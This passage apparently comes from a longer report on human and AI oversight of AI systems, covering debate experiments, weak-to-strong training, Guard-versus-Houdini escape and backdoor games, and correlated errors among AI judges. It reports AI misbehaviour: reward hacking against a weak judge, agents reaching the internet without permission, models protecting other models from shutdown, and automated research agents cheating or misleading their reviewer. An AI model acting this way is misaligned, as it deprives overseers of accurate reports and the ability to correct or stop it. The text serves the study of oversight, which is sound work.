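In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues did something similar with text, using debaters that could read a passage the judge couldn't see. Debate gave better results than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. So some of the benefit came from the debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, used weaker AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

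The person holding an off-switch may lack either information or skill. If she hasn't had time to read an agent's logs, a debater can show her the line that matters. If she has read them but doesn't understand the code, she lacks skill, and the evidence that debate helps with that is weaker.

Elasky and colleagues tested such gaps on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. One AI proposed an answer and defended it, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker AI that saw the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

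| Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The first pair improved by only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

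Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, while rejecting about as many right ones as before. If the same happened when people reviewed an AI's plans, they would approve fewer dangerous plans and reject hardly any more safe ones. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

### How well people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and withheld no information from them. The questions covered unfamiliar technology, and about half the participants started with a mistaken belief. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy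 went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group had started ten points lower, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit than the difference in improvement. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not very good for a choice between two answers, since an off-switch holder with that accuracy would misjudge more than two debates in five.

Across the debate and group experiments, participants who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% in groups that voted with more weight given to confident members. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

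Weaker AI judges would be faster than people, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a copy that disagreed with the other two gave up its answer more often when it was right (25.8%) than when it was wrong (17.7%). A panel of copies is therefore a poor substitute for several independent judges.

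The judge's existing trust in the AI can also affect her verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This simpler variant of debate gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

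A debater can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

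The effect might be smaller in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's statements unchanged, whereas a good opponent would object to the tricks. But an AI trained to win could discover better tricks.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a model trains to win debates. Their model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, unchanging AI judged its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. With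 an answer key in training, accuracy reached 77.3%.

The gain of about two points is small, but the stability is valuable. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, although many of the solutions must have been correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit risked cutting details the judge needed. The main advantage of the AI that out-persuaded champion debaters was also that it said more. In an off-switch debate, a critic that always won would get every system it examined halted.

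### Debating whether to stop an AI

When an alarm goes off, the holder could have one AI argue for stopping the agent and another for letting it continue. Each would have to cite records she can open. At OpenAI on 27 June, staff saw agents moving around the network and decided that the test could go on. An AI arguing for a stop might have found that agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and presented both pieces of evidence together. The staff might still have let the test continue, but they would have known more of the facts.

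Such a debate can be quick. The ones that Carro and colleagues used had six statements of up to 100 words each, which take about three minutes to read and leave plenty of time to check records within OpenAI's 30-minute limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives some theoretical support, since in its mathematical model a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript to reach the right verdict. But the model measures inspection in bits of text, and a person may need a long time to understand a single line.

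At the pace of the July attack, agents would take about eight more actions while the holder was reading a debate. She could prevent this by pausing them first. Holding a debate before every action would be impractical, because the reading alone would take 22 weeks of full-time work for the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the person's verdicts, but the holder would then depend on an AI judge that a debater might learn to fool.

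Debate also works much better for questions that a record can settle. A judge can check a network log to see whether an agent left its test environment, and a written rule, if one exists, to see whether it was allowed to. But no record can settle whether a model will help someone build a weapon next year, or whether that risk justifies shutting down a system that a hospital relies on. The debaters can give the reasons on each side, but the holder of the off-switch still has to weigh them, with all the biases seen in the experiments.

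Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater for admitting that a question can't be settled in the available time, provided it can show why. A company could treat that outcome as a reason to pause, as OpenAI's rule already treats unresolved alarms. The debater arguing for a stop would then have an incentive to always claim that the question can't be settled, so the judge would have to be strict about the proof.

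The holder of the off-switch also has to choose the debaters. If both are copies of the suspect system, the copy arguing for a shutdown may not try very hard. The copies compete for points during training, but a real shutdown would affect both, and AI agents have interfered with other agents' shutdowns in experiments. A model from a different developer would have less reason to hold back, but if it were much weaker than the suspect system, it might not be able to refute that system's lies.

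## Chains of AI overseers and the measured cost of a capability gap

A person who can't follow a very capable AI may still be able to check a modest one. If she can establish that the modest AI is trustworthy, it could check a slightly stronger AI, which could then check an even stronger one, and so on up to a system that no person could oversee directly. The hope is that checking across several small capability gaps is easier than checking across one large gap.

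### Training a model to do what a person and its copies can do together

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed an early version called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model, so together they can answer harder questions.

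One of their test tasks is like following arrows on a map with 64 places, where each place has one arrow leading to another. Suppose the model can follow only one arrow. To find out where two arrows lead, the person asks one copy of the model where the first arrow leads, then asks another copy where the arrow from that place leads. Once the model has learned to answer two-arrow questions directly, the person can use it the same way to answer four-arrow questions, and after six rounds it can follow 64 arrows.

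The model learned five tasks of this sort almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a short program split up the problems instead of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up a real problem, such as securing a large computer network, without leaving out anything important.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes using AI helpers to judge work instead of producing it. A reward model predicts how a person would rate an AI's work, and developers use its ratings to train the AI. If the AI writes novels, a person would take far too long to rate them alone. One helper could summarise a novel's plot and another could check its grammar, and the person could rate the novel from their reports. The person would have trained those helpers earlier in the same way, on easier tasks. This method, called recursive reward modelling, works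 only if judging the parts is easier than writing the whole.

The paper acknowledges that the user does "a smaller and smaller part" of the evaluation as the chain of AI helpers grows. It leaves open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to bigger ones in the next AI.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this kind of oversight on real language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in the role of the human. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. The strong model may already know how to do the task, in which case imperfect labels could be enough to show it what people want.

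They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. This result is the most worrying for oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

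Burns and colleagues also built a short chain of models, in which each model labelled examples for the next larger one. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, where going directly from a small model to a much larger one had worked badly. It helped only a little with the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

The experiment may make oversight look easier than it will be. GPT-4 had already been trained on huge amounts of human writing, including examples of human-level performance on these tasks, before its weak teacher labelled anything. A superhuman system might have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating its teacher's.

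Later work has not removed these difficulties. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the student's results depend on how good the teacher is, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

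### Four games between a guard and an escape artist

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the Houdini's rating is d points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

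1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, about 9% if it is 400 behind and 1% if it is 800 behind.

Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings in each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points above the starting Guard in general ability and the developer used the best number of rungs.

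| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the Houdini has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge learns almost nothing from the debaters. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other games' scores, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

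General ability doesn't always improve play. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship as a sloping line between two plateaus. Below some level of ability a player can't play the game at all, and above another level it already plays perfectly. In their example, two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who manages to stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so extra general ability doesn't help a player who already knows this.

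An overseer is better off when greater capability still improves its own performance but no longer improves the attacker's. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better Guards (overseers) but hardly better Houdinis (attackers). In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot than weaker models' working backdoors.

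### How many rungs to use

More steps in the chain make each check easier but add checks that can fail. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that the task favours the overseer, so a Guard is 400 points better than a Houdini of the same general ability. Suppose also that people trust a Guard whose general ability is 800 points below that of the AI they want to oversee. With n equal steps, each Houdini is 800/n − 400 points better at the game than the Guard checking it.

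| Rungs | Houdini's lead at each rung | Chance that each rung holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four oversight steps works best in this case. It is almost four times as likely to succeed as a single check, but it still fails two times out of three.

If the task gave the Guard no advantage, oversight would succeed 1% of the time with one rung and only 0.8% with two, so adding rungs can't make up for the missing advantage. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight tasks in which Guards start ahead and gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do. Records that an agent can't edit probably help with this, because the agent then has to hide its actions instead of just lying about them.

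### What the games can't show

The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points of general ability, from a small Llama model to a version of GPT-4o, so the success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues also ran each check separately and calculated how a whole chain would perform, rather than building one.

The Houdinis were ordinary chatbots following instructions to cheat. In Wargames, another AI narrated the story and decided whether the escape had succeeded, so winning was very different from breaking out of a data centre. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts, which suggests that the players relied partly on stock fiction.

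The games are more useful for comparing oversight tasks than for estimating the risk at an AI company, but they give a reason to distrust any plan that relies on one big step.

### Five rungs that each hold 90% of the time

A chain of AI overseers can be unreliable even if every link looks reliable. If each of five links holds with probability 0.9 and they fail independently, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure that the whole chain holds, a developer would need each link to hold about 98% of the time.

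If the rungs tend to fail on the same occasions, the whole ladder succeeds more than 59% of the time, though never more than 90%. But one failure could also cause the next, because an AI that slips past its overseer goes on to oversee a stronger AI and could deliberately let it pass.

A developer also has to repeat this with every new generation of models. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping oversight for good, it is more likely than not that at least one of the first seven will escape. At one generation every six months, seven generations take three and a half years.

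One remedy is to put two AI overseers on each rung and let either raise the alarm. If each misses a danger 10% of the time, independently of the other, both miss it 1% of the time, and the five-rung ladder holds with probability 95%. If they always miss the same dangers, the extra overseers add nothing and the probability stays at 59%.

### Overseers with the same blind spots

AI models share many more mistakes than independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

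k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above about 2.6. Human holders who all read the same report have the same problem, but a developer can at least give them different evidence. AI judges can make the same mistake even with different evidence if they learned it in training.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones would, and changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

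A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. When models disagree about whether an agent is dangerous, it would be better to show a person the disagreement than to accept the majority's answer.

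The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend and showed that AI judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

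Goel and colleagues also found that strong students gained more from weak teachers that differed from them. The best AI overseer would therefore be about as capable as the system it checks but would make different mistakes. If capable models keep becoming more alike, such an overseer will be hard to find.

An AI overseer might also notice a danger and not report it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers found leading models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. The scenarios were fictional, and the cause is unknown. A chain of AI overseers would be most exposed to this behaviour when an honest report mattered most, because that report could lead to a shutdown.

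### Automated researchers and the failures they fixed

There is also encouraging evidence that AI can help to correct other AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

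The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, two areas they had not worked on. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it raised the score by telling the student to choose that answer and ignore its overseer, the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

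*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on a broader project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results. The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvement also appeared on tests they had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

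Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had tackled, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favors the agents, because each researcher had only one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In the experiment most relevant to a chain of AI overseers, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In an automated audit of all ten behaviours, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is a good result for about 2,400 examples. But the capability gap was very small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on a common index and the early Opus 158, and the early Opus had already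 received some safety training.

People had chosen the ten problems because good tests for them existed. An agent can't work on failures that nobody has thought to measure, and these may be the failures that most justify stopping an AI. Anthropic adds that the audit is a stand-in for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements persist after heavy training on other tasks.

The project's monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, but a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

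*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could go wrong even if every agent is honest. Much safety research requires judgement, and the agents and the people checking them may overlook the same error. The developer would then release the next model, wrongly believing it was safe, and use it to check the one after that. An obvious failure would do less harm because the developer would know to stop.

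### What the person at the bottom still controls

In the August project, people still chose the tests, set the rules and decided which results to believe. Someone at the bottom of a ladder of AI overseers has the same kind of control, since she chooses the first AI to trust, decides what counts as a failure and can still order a stop. But if everything she learns about the AI at the top comes from other machines, she will order a stop only when their reports give her a reason to.

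OpenAI's alert system already works a little like this, with up to three layers of automated review before it pages a person. If each of three layers passed on 90% of real dangers, independently of the others, staff would hear about 73% of them and could do nothing about the rest, even with a good off-switch.

She can get around this by sometimes checking reports herself instead of relying on the machines. Suppose she compares 100 randomly chosen reports with the original records each week. If 2% of the reports reaching her are false, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one false report that week. If only one in 10,000 is false, her chance is 1%, so random checks are much better at exposing frequent lying than a single well-chosen lie.

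A person who relies on a chain of AI overseers could test the whole chain with planted errors, just as she could test a human reviewer. Someone she trusts would plant dangerous actions in the work of the AI at the top and count how many warnings reach her. Because this tests the overseers together, she doesn't have to assume that they fail independently. But the overseers may find planted actions easier to spot than real ones.

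Both methods depend on her being able to recognise a false report or a dangerous action when she sees the original evidence. In its April report, Anthropic warned that AI research could become an "alien science" whose results people can no longer verify. She would then still have the records and the switch, but she couldn't judge what she was reading. Before that happens, she can withhold permission to train the next AI if nobody can explain to her, in terms she can test for herself, how the last one was checked.
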